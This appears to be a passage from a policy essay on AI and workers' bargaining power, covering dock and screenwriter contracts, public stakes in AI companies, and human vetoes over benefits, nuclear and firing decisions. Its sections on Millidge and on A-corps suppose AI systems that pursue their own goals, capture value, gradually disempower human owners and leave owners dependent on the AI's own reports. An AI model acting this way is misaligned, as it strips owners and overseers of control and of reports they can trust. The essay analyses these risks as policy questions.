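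The contract gives selected clerks read-only access to the terminal's software so that they can see who has entered or changed information and detect violations. Here, understanding protects bargaining power, because dockworkers can't enforce a ban on automated clerical work unless they can tell when a machine has done it.

*Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, from the union activist publication Labor Notes, is more critical. At one semi-automated terminal in New Jersey, workers already moved containers by video feed, which meant managers could assign one person several cranes. The new staffing minimum limits this but still allows more semi-automated cranes, which need less labour overall than traditional ones. Cranes already in use keep their old staffing.

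A dispute at the Port of Virginia soon tested the contract. According to Virginia Mercury's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025), the union alleged that in April 2025 its members found new semi-automated cranes going up in Norfolk without notice. The terminal operator, which had signed the contract, replied that it couldn't comply because the port authority was buying and installing the equipment. The authority had created the operator because Virginia law forbids state agencies to bargain with unions. The union sued the authority, but a federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026. Chirls explains in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* that the decision rested mainly on technical aspects of the filing and that the union can sue again. A staffing rule should therefore bind the owner of the equipment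 as well as the employer.

It is hard to tell how many jobs the rules save. The West Coast, where a different union allows full automation, offers a comparison, but the ILA and the shipping company Maersk cite different measures. S&P Global (2023) reported that the ILA showed a video claiming that automation had eliminated about 600 jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Maersk responded with figures, quoted by IHS Markit, showing that the number of dockworkers paid for at least one hour there rose from 7,331 in 2019 to 7,550 in 2022. Both claims could be true, since more people can share fewer hours, and trade volumes also changed in those years.

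Employers also argue that automation can create work. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume with modern cranes. If that happened everywhere, a strict rule could eliminate some of the dockworkers' jobs it was meant to protect. But this is the employers' own example, and a larger volume doesn't show how much disruption each worker could still cause.

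The union relies on productivity as well as the contract. In August 2026 its president, Harold Daggett, told members that they had to move more containers per hour, according to ILA's *With Labor Day Fast Approaching in September* (2026). "We must show the shippers that we can do what machines cannot," he said. He evidently expects the ban to survive the next negotiation only if people remain nearly as productive as machines.

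### The screenwriters' AI terms

The Writers Guild of America, which represents Hollywood's screenwriters, won a contract in 2023 after a long strike. Its AI terms made it less profitable to replace writers but didn't set how many a studio must hire. The contract ran until 1 May 2026. Under the terms summarised by WGA (2023), AI can't write or rewrite literary material, and studios can't use its output to undermine a writer's credit or rights. Studios must also tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, and can't force them to use AI. WGAW's *Know Your Rights*, from the guild's western branch, explains that these protections rest on the contract not counting AI as a writer, which means nothing AI produces can count as literary material.

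In the bargaining example, these terms would weaken the firm's fallback. A studio can still generate a draft, but it can't treat the person who turns that draft into a script as merely polishing a machine's work. The rule also lets writers use AI if they want to and the company consents, so it burdens the studio less than a complete ban would.

The 2026 agreement, which lasts until May 2030, kept these protections and added little to them. If a studio licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the guild. The guild can then ask to discuss payment for the writers, but WGA does not describe a right to be paid. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the guild's summary "fairly light" on AI. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract* reported that members nevertheless approved the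 deal with more than 90% of the vote. Their negotiators had focused on rescuing the health fund.

The fund was in trouble partly because the industry had contracted, which left fewer jobs. The guild doesn't blame AI for the contraction, but it shows the limit of the 2023 terms, which protect only the writers a studio hires. A separate clause requires some series to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, and from January 2027 it will cover more pay-television and high-budget streaming programmes. But WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* specifies that the extension applies only to programmes filming in the United States or Canada, so a producer can avoid it by filming elsewhere.

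### The firemen on diesel locomotives

American railways provide a longer record of what happens when required work loses its purpose. On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire and watched the boiler. Diesel locomotives have no fire or boiler, but in 1937 the major railways agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on most of them. Diesels were still rare, so the agreement cost the railways little. By the end of the 1950s, diesels had replaced nearly all steam engines, and the railways were paying tens of thousands of firemen under the agreement.

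The railways called this featherbedding, or paying for unneeded work. The union answered that a second person in the cab kept a lookout and could take over if the driver fell ill. A presidential commission sided with the railways on freight and yard trains in 1962. In the summer of 1963, Congress prohibited a threatened national strike and sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration. That November, the arbitrators allowed the railways to eliminate up to 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Firemen with at least ten years' service could generally stay until they retired or left.

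The bargaining example can reproduce this history. Suppose AI improves until the firm can produce 100 alone and the worker adds nothing. Without a rule, the firm would make no offer. With the same penalty of 30, its fallback is 70, so agreement adds 100 − 20 − 70 = 10 and the worker earns 25. A refusal now costs the firm only 5, compared with 17.5 when the worker was useful, while the gain from evading the rule has grown from 15 to 25. As the worker contributes less, the rule protects less leverage and the employer has more reason to attack it.

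The requirement lasted 26 years, so it largely worked for the men who spent their careers under it. It ended when Congress took away the union's power to strike, which the union had used to defend the rule. The dockworkers also depend on the government to let them strike. Labor Notes points out that presidents of both parties have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to intervene in port disputes. Joe Biden chose not to do so during the 2024 strike, and Donald Trump then publicly backed the union against automation.

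### What parliaments propose

Few workers can stop a country's trade in three days. Benefits officials or call-centre staff who want similar protection would probably need a law, and legislators have so far shown more interest in spreading AI than in restraining it. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Where speakers proposed a response to AI's effects on work, they favoured the following:

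| Response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Supporting adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation | 2.3% |

Required human staff would fall within the second group, along with robot taxes, limits on surveillance and a greater say for workers. Proposals to require human staff must therefore be rarer than the group's total of 21.8%. The radical left favoured restriction most clearly. Radical-right parties sided with the mainstream right in promoting adoption, although many of their voters have jobs at risk from automation. Governing parties also leaned further towards adoption than opposition parties. These positions could still change, because they were expressed in speeches rather than laws, and even in 2026 less than 1% of speeches dealt with AI and work.

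For now, steering probably has the best political chance. A government that already funds AI adoption could attach the joint-and-solo test to its grants without having to persuade anyone to restrict the technology.

### Whether a stopgap is worth having

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will evade them and countries without them may pull ahead. How much a country loses to rivals depends on whether the work can move. A shipper can't unload goods for Savannah in Rotterdam, although some cargo could go through the automated terminals on the West Coast. A television producer can move filming abroad much more easily. Care homes, schools and benefits offices have to be near the people they serve, so a country can require human staff there without losing the work to a rival. The requirement still raises taxes or prices, and those costs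 eventually affect the country's exporters too. Requiring human work is least suited to software, finance and military planning, where a rival gains quickly by doing without human workers.

Drago and Laine accept that keeping people useful is no permanent fix, but they think it still matters because each additional year in which firms need workers lets more people acquire skills, savings and a share in the AI economy, and gives voters time to react. They worry most about a society recognising and undergoing full automation within one election cycle. They compare this to Russia's rapid privatisation in the 1990s, when a few oligarchs took over much of the economy before institutions could restrain them.

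AI may be able to do long tasks sooner than Drago and Laine thought. In 2025 they cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, of how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. That length was doubling about every seven months, and on that trend it would be almost seven years before systems could complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at about four months. At that pace, the same progress would take roughly four years. Both estimates concern well-defined tasks, and Drago and Laine expect AI to take longer to learn vague work that depends on context.

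Whether the extra years help also depends on how people use them. When containers began to replace loose cargo, the dockworkers' union negotiated a royalty, starting in 1960, on each ton of container cargo its members had not packed or unpacked. Employers still pay it, decades after most of that work left the docks. The firemen's union spent its 26 years defending the job itself, and its members ended up with severance terms and protection for the longest-serving. A temporary requirement is therefore most valuable to a group that trades it for a claim that doesn't depend on doing the work, and does so while a refusal can still hurt the employer. Even the royalty is not fully independent of the work, since the union has to defend it in every new contract.

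If legally required jobs keep wages and employment figures stable, voters may see no reason to prepare for the requirements to end. A legislature could reduce this risk by setting a review date for each requirement and publishing how much real work the protected jobs still involve.

### When a human role has become a formality

Workers can keep their titles and salaries even when they no longer contribute anything. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a study of more than 20 companies by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Workers there were supervising automated systems more and operating processes by hand less, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. This doesn't show that they lost influence. A supervisor may have more leverage than the ten operators she replaced if only she can restart a failed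 production line, but she has almost none if she only confirms that the line is running.

The clearest test of whether a worker is needed is to compare results with and without them, excluding the legal penalty. In the first version of the bargaining example, the firm produced 100 with the worker and 75 without, so the worker added 25. In the later version the worker added nothing, and the firm lost money from an absence only because of the rule. An ordinary week may be too short for this comparison. The firemen's union argued that its members mattered in emergencies, which are rare, so a fair trial has to include simulated failures.

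Several other signs are visible without a trial:

- **The employer leaves the post vacant.** A manager who needs the work done hires quickly, while one who needs only to satisfy the rule can wait for an inspection.
- **The employer stops training successors.** Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, even before it does.
- **Each person approves more actions in less time.** Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in August 2026 that repeated requests for approval may make people pay less attention.
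- **Nobody can take over.** The same three researchers warn that long periods of automation can erode the skills that supervision requires. Regular practice without the system would reveal this.

The wording of a rule can make these problems more or less likely. The dockworkers' crane clause gives the operator control over the container, so an employer can't comply by seating someone beside a machine they don't control. The gate clause only requires a clerk to watch and confirm. If cameras become more reliable than people at reading container numbers, that clerk will be in the fireman's position, and the union would do better to trade the job for something lasting before an arbitrator takes it away.

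## Giving people ownership of AI capital

The dockworkers' royalty pays them for cargo they no longer pack, but only because their union keeps defending it. A share in a company needs less defending, because its owner collects the income whether or not anyone wants her work, and courts protect the share as property. A government could prepare people for automation by giving them part ownership of the machines.

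A stake in AI capital provides an income, but it may or may not come with a vote and the right to sell, and someone else may be able to cancel it. Two schemes that pay the same dividend can therefore leave people in very different positions.

### Accounts, funds and shares

The simplest design gives each person an investment account. The United States already does this for children through "Trump accounts", created by a law of July 2025. The Treasury offers $1,000 to open one for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into low-fee funds that track an index of US shares, and the child generally can't withdraw it before the year she turns 18. At 7% growth a year, the grant would be worth about $3,380 by then. She owns the account, so a later government would find it hard to take back, but the fund manager casts the shareholder votes.

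An index fund also misses companies whose shares don't trade publicly. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, calls this trend the "privatization of returns". His example is xAI, which the sultan of Oman could buy into but an American saving for retirement could not.

A public wealth fund could buy such shares on everyone's behalf. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed one that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which calls its ideas "early and exploratory", does not mention voting rights and leaves open where the money would come from. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has elsewhere suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares.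 If the fund never sold any of these shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and more than half after 28.

Altman has since suggested a smaller plan, in which OpenAI and its main American rivals would each give up 5% of their shares. He raised it in early talks with the Trump administration, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, which relays a Financial Times report from July 2026. OpenAI's 5% was worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 per American. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, each American would get about $6 a year. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* objects that the stake would align the public with the profits of AI vendors. A government that earns money from a company may also hesitate to regulate it.

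Senator Bernie Sanders released a bill in June to give the public a stake in AI companies (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue would hand over half their stock in a one-time tax, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The stock would go into a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, and a 5% dividend would pay each American a little over $1,000 a year.

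Unlike OpenAI's proposal, the Sanders plan is explicit about control. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reported before the bill's introduction that the government would hold voting shares and get equal representation on each company's board. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and could block decisions that hurt the public, according to Android Authority's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*. The president would choose its members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would have to approve them. Citizens would therefore influence the companies only through politicians, and a president who dominated the commission would have power over the leading AI companies as well as the state.

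TAG24 gave the bill virtually no chance of passing. Within the administration, the Treasury secretary preferred to put any AI shares into Trump accounts, while the commerce secretary preferred a wealth fund. No government appears to have enacted a public stake in the leading AI developers by October 2026. The nearest American precedent is the government's purchase of 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so its large stake gives it very little say in the company.

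### Stakes tied to a job or an AI system

Companies can also give shares to their workers. In a common American arrangement, the employee stock ownership plan, a trust holds the shares. At a private company the trustee usually votes them, but workers decide how to vote on events such as a merger or the sale of the whole business. When workers leave, the company generally has to buy out the shares they have earned, so a company that automated every job would end up with no worker-owners. The plan also provides nothing to people the company never hired.

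In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine propose that each person have AI agents closely aligned to them, which would do business on their behalf and earn them an income. The state would tax the person rather than the agents. Having such agents could preserve some of people's bargaining power if the agents' work relied on knowledge or judgement that only their users had. But no firm would pay more for a person's agent than it would cost to rent an equally good one elsewhere. People would also depend on whoever supplied their agents, who could raise the price or end the service. Drago and Laine therefore want cheap, open models and hardware that people control themselves.

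The remaining design is a company that people own and AI systems run. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose such "A-corps" mainly as a way to establish legally which AI system did what. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and be a party to lawsuits. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate. The human owner would first give this certificate to an AI manager, which could then pass limited permissions to other AI systems. Profits would belong to the owner, but the manager could take any lawful action without asking her.

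| Design | Who votes | Who can sell | Who can cancel or weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual account | Usually the fund manager | The account holder, once the rules allow withdrawals | Legislature, by ending new grants or changing the tax rules |
| Public wealth fund | The fund's managers | The fund | Legislature, through the budget |
| Public half-share in AI firms | A commission | The commission, as far as the law allows | Legislature |
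| Worker shares | Usually a trustee; workers on a merger or sale | The worker, usually on leaving | Employer, by ending new grants |
| Personal AI agent | Nobody; the user gives the instructions | The user, if the licence permits | Supplier, unless the user owns the model and hardware |
| A-corp | The human owner, but an AI manager acts | The human owner | Legislature, which defines this type of company |

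### A dividend in the bargaining example

After AI raised the firm's fallback to 75, the worker earned 22.5 and her refusal to work cost the firm 2.5. Suppose the state taxes the firm 15, whether or not it employs anyone, and pays her an unconditional dividend of 15. Her income rises to 37.5 and the firm's falls to 62.5, the same incomes as under the rule that required human staff.

| | Worker's income | Firm's income | Cost to the firm of a refusal |
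|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 22.5 | 77.5 | 2.5 |
| Rule requiring human staff | 37.5 | 62.5 | 17.5 |
| Dividend of 15 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 2.5 |

The dividend doesn't change the cost of a refusal because the worker receives the 15, and the other side pays it, either way. Incomes are the same under the two policies, but the worker has seven times as much leverage under the rule.

The dividend does reduce what she loses by refusing. If she walks out, her income falls from 37.5 to 35, rather than to 20 as it would under the rule. Workers with dividends could therefore hold out longer in a strike, but a long strike achieves little if the firm loses almost nothing from it.

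Voting shares can give workers leverage that a dividend alone does not. If the 15 came from shares whose holders could dismiss the managers, the managers would have to take the workers' wishes seriously even when the firm didn't need their work. But the workers would need enough votes to win, and they would have to know what to vote for.

### Alaska's dividend

People who receive a dividend without owning the shares can still defend it by voting. Alaska, for example, has paid its residents a dividend since 1982. The Next Web (2026) compares OpenAI's proposed fund to Alaska's, and OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists Alaska's and Norway's funds among the models worth studying.

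Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Under a later law, the state used part of the earnings to pay almost every resident an equal dividend. Residents can't sell their share of the fund or vote on its investments.

By 1999 low oil prices had left the state short of money. It asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings for the budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. The vote was advisory, but 83% said no, and politicians left the dividend formula alone for more than 15 years.

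Then oil prices collapsed again. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, so each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the governor could not veto the money because the statute had already committed it to dividends.

The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in August 2017. The state constitution generally forbids laws that reserve future revenue for a particular purpose, and the court found that the 1976 amendment had made no exception for dividends. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend each year like other spending, and the governor can veto it. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy was elected governor after promising full dividends, but the legislature usually approved less than the old formula required. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one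 in 1982, not adjusted for inflation.

The constitution protected the fund's capital but not the people's income from it. Voters could deter politicians from cutting the dividend while other money was available, but they couldn't protect it once it competed with schools and roads for funding. The founders of an AI fund could write the dividend into the constitution as well, though this would force deeper cuts to other spending in a bad year. They could also transfer the shares to accounts that people own. This would be harder to reverse than a budget decision, but people could then sell their stakes at low prices when they needed cash.

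### Economic models of full automation

Alaska pays a supplement to people who mostly live on other income. After full automation, returns on capital might have to support nearly everyone. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, examine who would receive those returns. In their framework, production combines physical capital, including chips and robots, with thinking, which people or AI can supply. More thinking achieves little without machines to carry it out. A simple version of their equation gives:

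output = 2 ÷ (1/hardware + 1/thinking)

hardware's share of income = thinking ÷ (hardware + thinking)

With 100 units each of hardware and thinking, output is 100 and hardware owners receive half the income. If AI raises the supply of thinking to 900 while hardware stays at 100, output rises only to 180 and hardware owners receive 90% of the income. These hypothetical numbers illustrate why Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of chips and robots eventually to receive almost all income. A public fund that held shares only in AI model developers might therefore own the wrong assets. It would also need stakes in data centres, chips and robots.

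Growiec and colleagues report how unequally Americans own such assets, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of listed shares. If income shifted from wages to shares, income inequality would rise towards the higher figures.

They conclude that the two policies most likely to reduce inequality lastingly are giving everybody capital and paying a basic income, funded by taxes on capital, that rises with capital income. The link to capital income is essential because a fixed payment would shrink relative to it. If capital income per person rose from £20,000 to £80,000, a basic income fixed at £10,000 would fall from half of capital income to an eighth.

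The framework assumes that AI remains aligned with human interests and that each factor earns roughly what it contributes. It leaves out much of how markets and households behave, and by design makes no quantitative forecasts. It also measures inequality rather than power, so it can't show whether people should prefer shares to a monthly payment. In the framework, AI profits that go to foreigners have the same effect on inequality within a country as profits that go to autonomous AI systems. This matters for most of the world, because a country without leading AI companies can't pass a law giving its citizens a half stake in them. It would have to buy foreign shares or tax whatever capital it can reach.

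Taxes on AI profits might also raise too little at first. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an earlier stage, in which AI replaces one group of workers while others build AI or do jobs it can't do. If a monopolist supplies the AI, its profits initially grow more slowly than the replaced workers' losses. To compensate them fully, the government would also have to tax the workers who build AI, whose wages are rising. Later, taxing the monopolist's profits would be enough to maintain the replaced workers' old standard of living. This favours putting shares into a fund early, because share prices already reflect profits investors expect years later.

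In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect governments to rely more on taxing consumption as wages shrink. But if autonomous AI systems eventually used most resources themselves, a tax on what people buy would miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing such systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch. Suppose AI capital of 100 grows by 20% a year. If people take all the growth, they get 20 every year. If they take half, they get 10 in the first year, but the capital keeps growing and they get more than 20 a year from the ninth year on. The best tax rate therefore depends on how long people are willing to wait.

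Harvesting works only if people can still collect the tax. Owners can move capital to countries with lower rates, and Trammell argues that under full automation, a steeply progressive capital tax would have to be global to prevent extreme inequality.

### Why owners might lose their position

Even if people owned all the capital at the start, they might not keep control of it. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares these owners to the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most capital and controlled politics, so they should have been able to buy the factories and railways. Within a century or two they had lost their dominance, peacefully in many countries.

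One reason, in Millidge's view, is that the new wealth took unfamiliar forms. Most growth came from new companies, which investors missed if they spread their money only across existing ones. Successful new companies also soon needed little outside money because they could reinvest their profits.

Landowners also lacked information about industry. They knew what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything above his living costs. They didn't know what a factory would earn on the same land, but the industrialist did, so he could pay the market rent and keep the rest. Millidge expects AI agents that trade for themselves to keep part of the value they create in the same way and reinvest it.

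He argues that any such leak eventually dilutes the original owners, even if it is only 1%. How quickly this happens depends on its size. Suppose the economy's capital keeps doubling, people reinvest everything, and AI systems capture a fixed fraction of the gains on people's capital each time:

people's share after *n* doublings = (1 − leak ÷ 2)ⁿ

With a leak of 1%, people still own 95% after ten doublings, and it takes nearly 140 doublings for their share to fall to half. But Millidge thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value. With a leak of 50%, people own less than 6% after ten doublings, although they are almost 58 times as rich as at the start. Millidge accepts that people might live very well while this happened, but they would lose influence over the economy.

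Living on the returns makes the problem worse. If a fund earns 20% a year and pays 5% of its value to citizens, it grows by only 15%. If the economy's total capital grows by 20% a year, the fund's share of it would fall by more than half within 20 years.

When *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families who survived, mostly British ones, and leaves out the nobles who lost everything to revolution or land reform. Even if the heirs did well, their wealth is a weak argument against Millidge, who expects owners to stay rich.

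A better reply is that the aristocrats couldn't own the industrialists. Christiano points out in *Machine intelligence and capital* that machines, unlike people, can belong to whoever produced them. Another LessWrong commenter imagined an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of capital also had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Those aristocrats would have lost little to newcomers, and people whose AI systems reliably served them would also lose little.

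This reply works only if AI systems are aligned with their owners, and it doesn't help people who don't own any. Millidge also sees little commercial reason to build AI systems that pursue their own long-term goals, but he expects some to appear through mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy. His main remedy is to stop AI populations that can trade and support themselves from forming, which would require rules on what AI systems may own or decide.

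A government can also keep replenishing the public's stake. Altman's proposed annual tax, paid in shares, would cover companies founded ten years from now once they grew large enough, while a one-time transfer could miss them. Such a tax depends on political power, which Millidge expects to outlast people's economic power.

### Whether scattered owners control anything

Owning part of a company gives people power over it only if they can use their rights as owners. Suppose a better decision at an AI company would add $1 billion to a fund that belongs equally to 340 million Americans. Each would gain about $3, so hardly anyone would spend an evening reading the company's accounts. Managers, whose careers depend on the company, know far more about it. Millidge argues that investors therefore control little even today, and would control less if AI managers worked faster than any person could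 follow.

Often the votes that control a company are not for sale. Mark Zuckerberg owns well under a fifth of Meta's shares but holds a majority of its votes. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business, so a 5% stake would not by itself entitle the public to choose any of them.

Scattered owners have sometimes won, however. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, persuaded other shareholders to replace three of the oil company's directors. It researched the company and made a case that the large index funds could assess. Most owners didn't need to understand ExxonMobil in detail, as long as they could judge the findings of someone who had a reason to investigate it.

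That would be harder at an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive competition to be those whose goals match the goals of their top AI managers, which may differ from those of their owners. An owner might receive large profits for years without knowing what the company was doing, and learn that it no longer served her only when the profits stopped. If she had only the manager's reports to help her decide whether to replace it, her vote would be worth very little.

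A public fund could employ analysts to read proposals and test the analysts by planting harmful ones, as an agency would test its benefits reviewers with planted errors. It could also require citizens to vote directly on the few questions they can judge without following the company's daily business. These might include a new class of shares that would dilute their votes, a sale of the fund's stake or a cut in the dividend. Alaska's voters could judge a smaller dividend cheque in 1999 without understanding their state fund's investments. Their vote was only advisory, though, and a vote on an AI fund would have to be binding.

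## Reserving decisions for humans

A binding public vote on an AI fund's dividend would be a veto point, because voters could block a cut. Legislators can create veto points for decisions as small as firing one worker or as large as launching a nuclear weapon. Whoever holds a veto has leverage over an organisation that could otherwise do without them.

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, calls such a holder a veto player, meaning a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. He was writing about presidents, parliamentary chambers and coalition parties, and argued that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and their views are further apart.

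On this definition, a veto protects whatever is already happening. If a woman receives a disability benefit, a human veto over cuts protects her. If she is still applying, a rule that a human must approve every award could leave her waiting for months. If an AI system already runs the benefits office, a veto over changes could keep that system in place. A legislature can avoid this by making the system's authorisation expire every two years unless a human panel renews it.

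### What happens if nobody acts

The strength of a veto depends mostly on what happens if its holder does nothing. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 benefit cuts a week, 100 of them mistaken, and the only official who reviews them has time to study 200. She recognises nine mistakes in ten and never blocks a sound cut. Her 200 files contain about 20 mistakes, so she catches about 18.

If cuts go ahead unless she stops them, the 800 she never opened take effect, including 80 mistaken ones. Counting the 2 mistakes she missed, 82 people wrongly lose money. If every cut needs her consent, only those 2 people wrongly lose money, but 720 justified cuts are delayed, and the state keeps paying in the meantime.

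The official has the same skill and hours under both rules, but her employer's incentives differ. When cuts go ahead by default, the office saves money by not hiring other reviewers. It has a reason to hire more when cuts require her approval, but also a reason to press her to approve them faster.

Military planners distinguish between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets, and "on the loop" if the operator can only intervene to stop a weapon that acts by itself.

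### What a veto is worth

In the bargaining example, the worker earned 22.5 after AI raised the firm's fallback to 75. If a law then forbids the firm to operate without her consent, its fallback drops to 0. Agreement now adds 100 − 20 − 0 = 80, and half of that raises her pay to 20 + 40 = 60. The staffing rule that cost the firm 30 to break raised her pay only to 37.5.

The veto loses most of this value if the firm can escape it. If the firm could move abroad and still earn 60, agreement would add only 20, and her share would fall to 30. A weak default has the same effect. Suppose the firm may run its AI system unless she stops it in time, which she manages in one case out of five. The firm can then expect 0.8 × 75 = 60 by ignoring her, so she again gets 30.

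| Holder's power | Firm's fallback | Holder's share | Cost to the firm of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 75 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Can object, and succeeds one time in five | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Must consent, but the firm can move abroad | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Must consent, and the firm can't move | 0 | 60 | 40 |

The worker in this example bargains for herself. An inspector who holds a veto on the public's behalf would be taking a bribe if she sold her consent, so in her case the share represents the concessions she can win for the public, such as a safer design or a slower introduction.

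A veto also has to survive attempts to abolish it, which is more likely if more people have to agree to its repeal. This is why a constitutional rule usually lasts longer than an ordinary statute. But a constitutional rule is also harder to correct if it turns out badly, and each added veto can make an institution harder for outsiders to understand.

### Designing the veto

Whoever drafts a veto has six things to settle. For cuts to a disability benefit, a weak and a strong version might look like this:

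| What to settle | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | "Significant" cuts | Any cut to a person's payment, and any software change that would cause one |
| The holder | "Appropriate staff" | A named medical assessor, with a named deputy |
| The default | The cut takes effect after ten days of silence | Payment continues until the assessor consents |
| The time | Whatever the queue allows | At least 20 minutes per file and at most 20 files a day |
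| The information | The system's score and a summary | The whole file, the alternatives the system rejected, and a way to question the claimant |
| Protection | Managers set a target for approvals | Only an independent panel can discipline the assessor over a refusal |

Once the assessor falls behind, the ten-day clause reduces an apparent requirement for consent to a right to object.

An assessor needs protection because she has no real veto if she would lose her job for refusing. Complete immunity would go too far, since she could then refuse everything out of spite or laziness. The claimant and the office should both be able to ask a second human to review her decision. Even with protection, she can use her veto well only if she understands what she is deciding.

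### Nuclear weapons

Governments have promised human control over the use of nuclear weapons more often than over almost any other decision. In the US defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress declared that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that principle, nothing launches until people act. However, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, gives the section's title as a "Sense of Congress", a form Congress generally uses to express a view without imposing a duty.

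In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement is a political commitment that doesn't define control or provide a way to check compliance. The Trump administration reaffirmed in May 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop. By July, according to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers still had no agreed definitions and were not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

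The United States may adopt a binding rule. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the next defence act that would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would not prohibit using AI for nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. If only the draft became law, a president could keep the decision to launch while an AI system chose the targets.

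For other weapons, the draft asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a way for operators to intervene. It largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which would require that operators be able to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave illegally or in unintended ways (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). This guarantees only a human on the loop, whose power to intervene depends on how fast the weapon acts.

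The House passed its version of the defence act in July, but Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that the Senate had not taken up its own bill. Both bills expire if Congress does not enact a final version before 3 January 2027.

### Firing and other decisions about individuals

California has a binding rule for a more ordinary decision: employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Under the law, signed on 30 September and reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), a human has to corroborate the system's output if the employer relies on it "primarily". If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it, so the default favours the worker. The law applies from 1 July 2027. In the Office of Senator McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*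 (2026), the law's sponsor described it as the first of its kind in the United States.

The law also shifts the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that the employer used an automated system. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Without this provision, a fired worker would have to prove how much weight her manager gave to a score she never saw.

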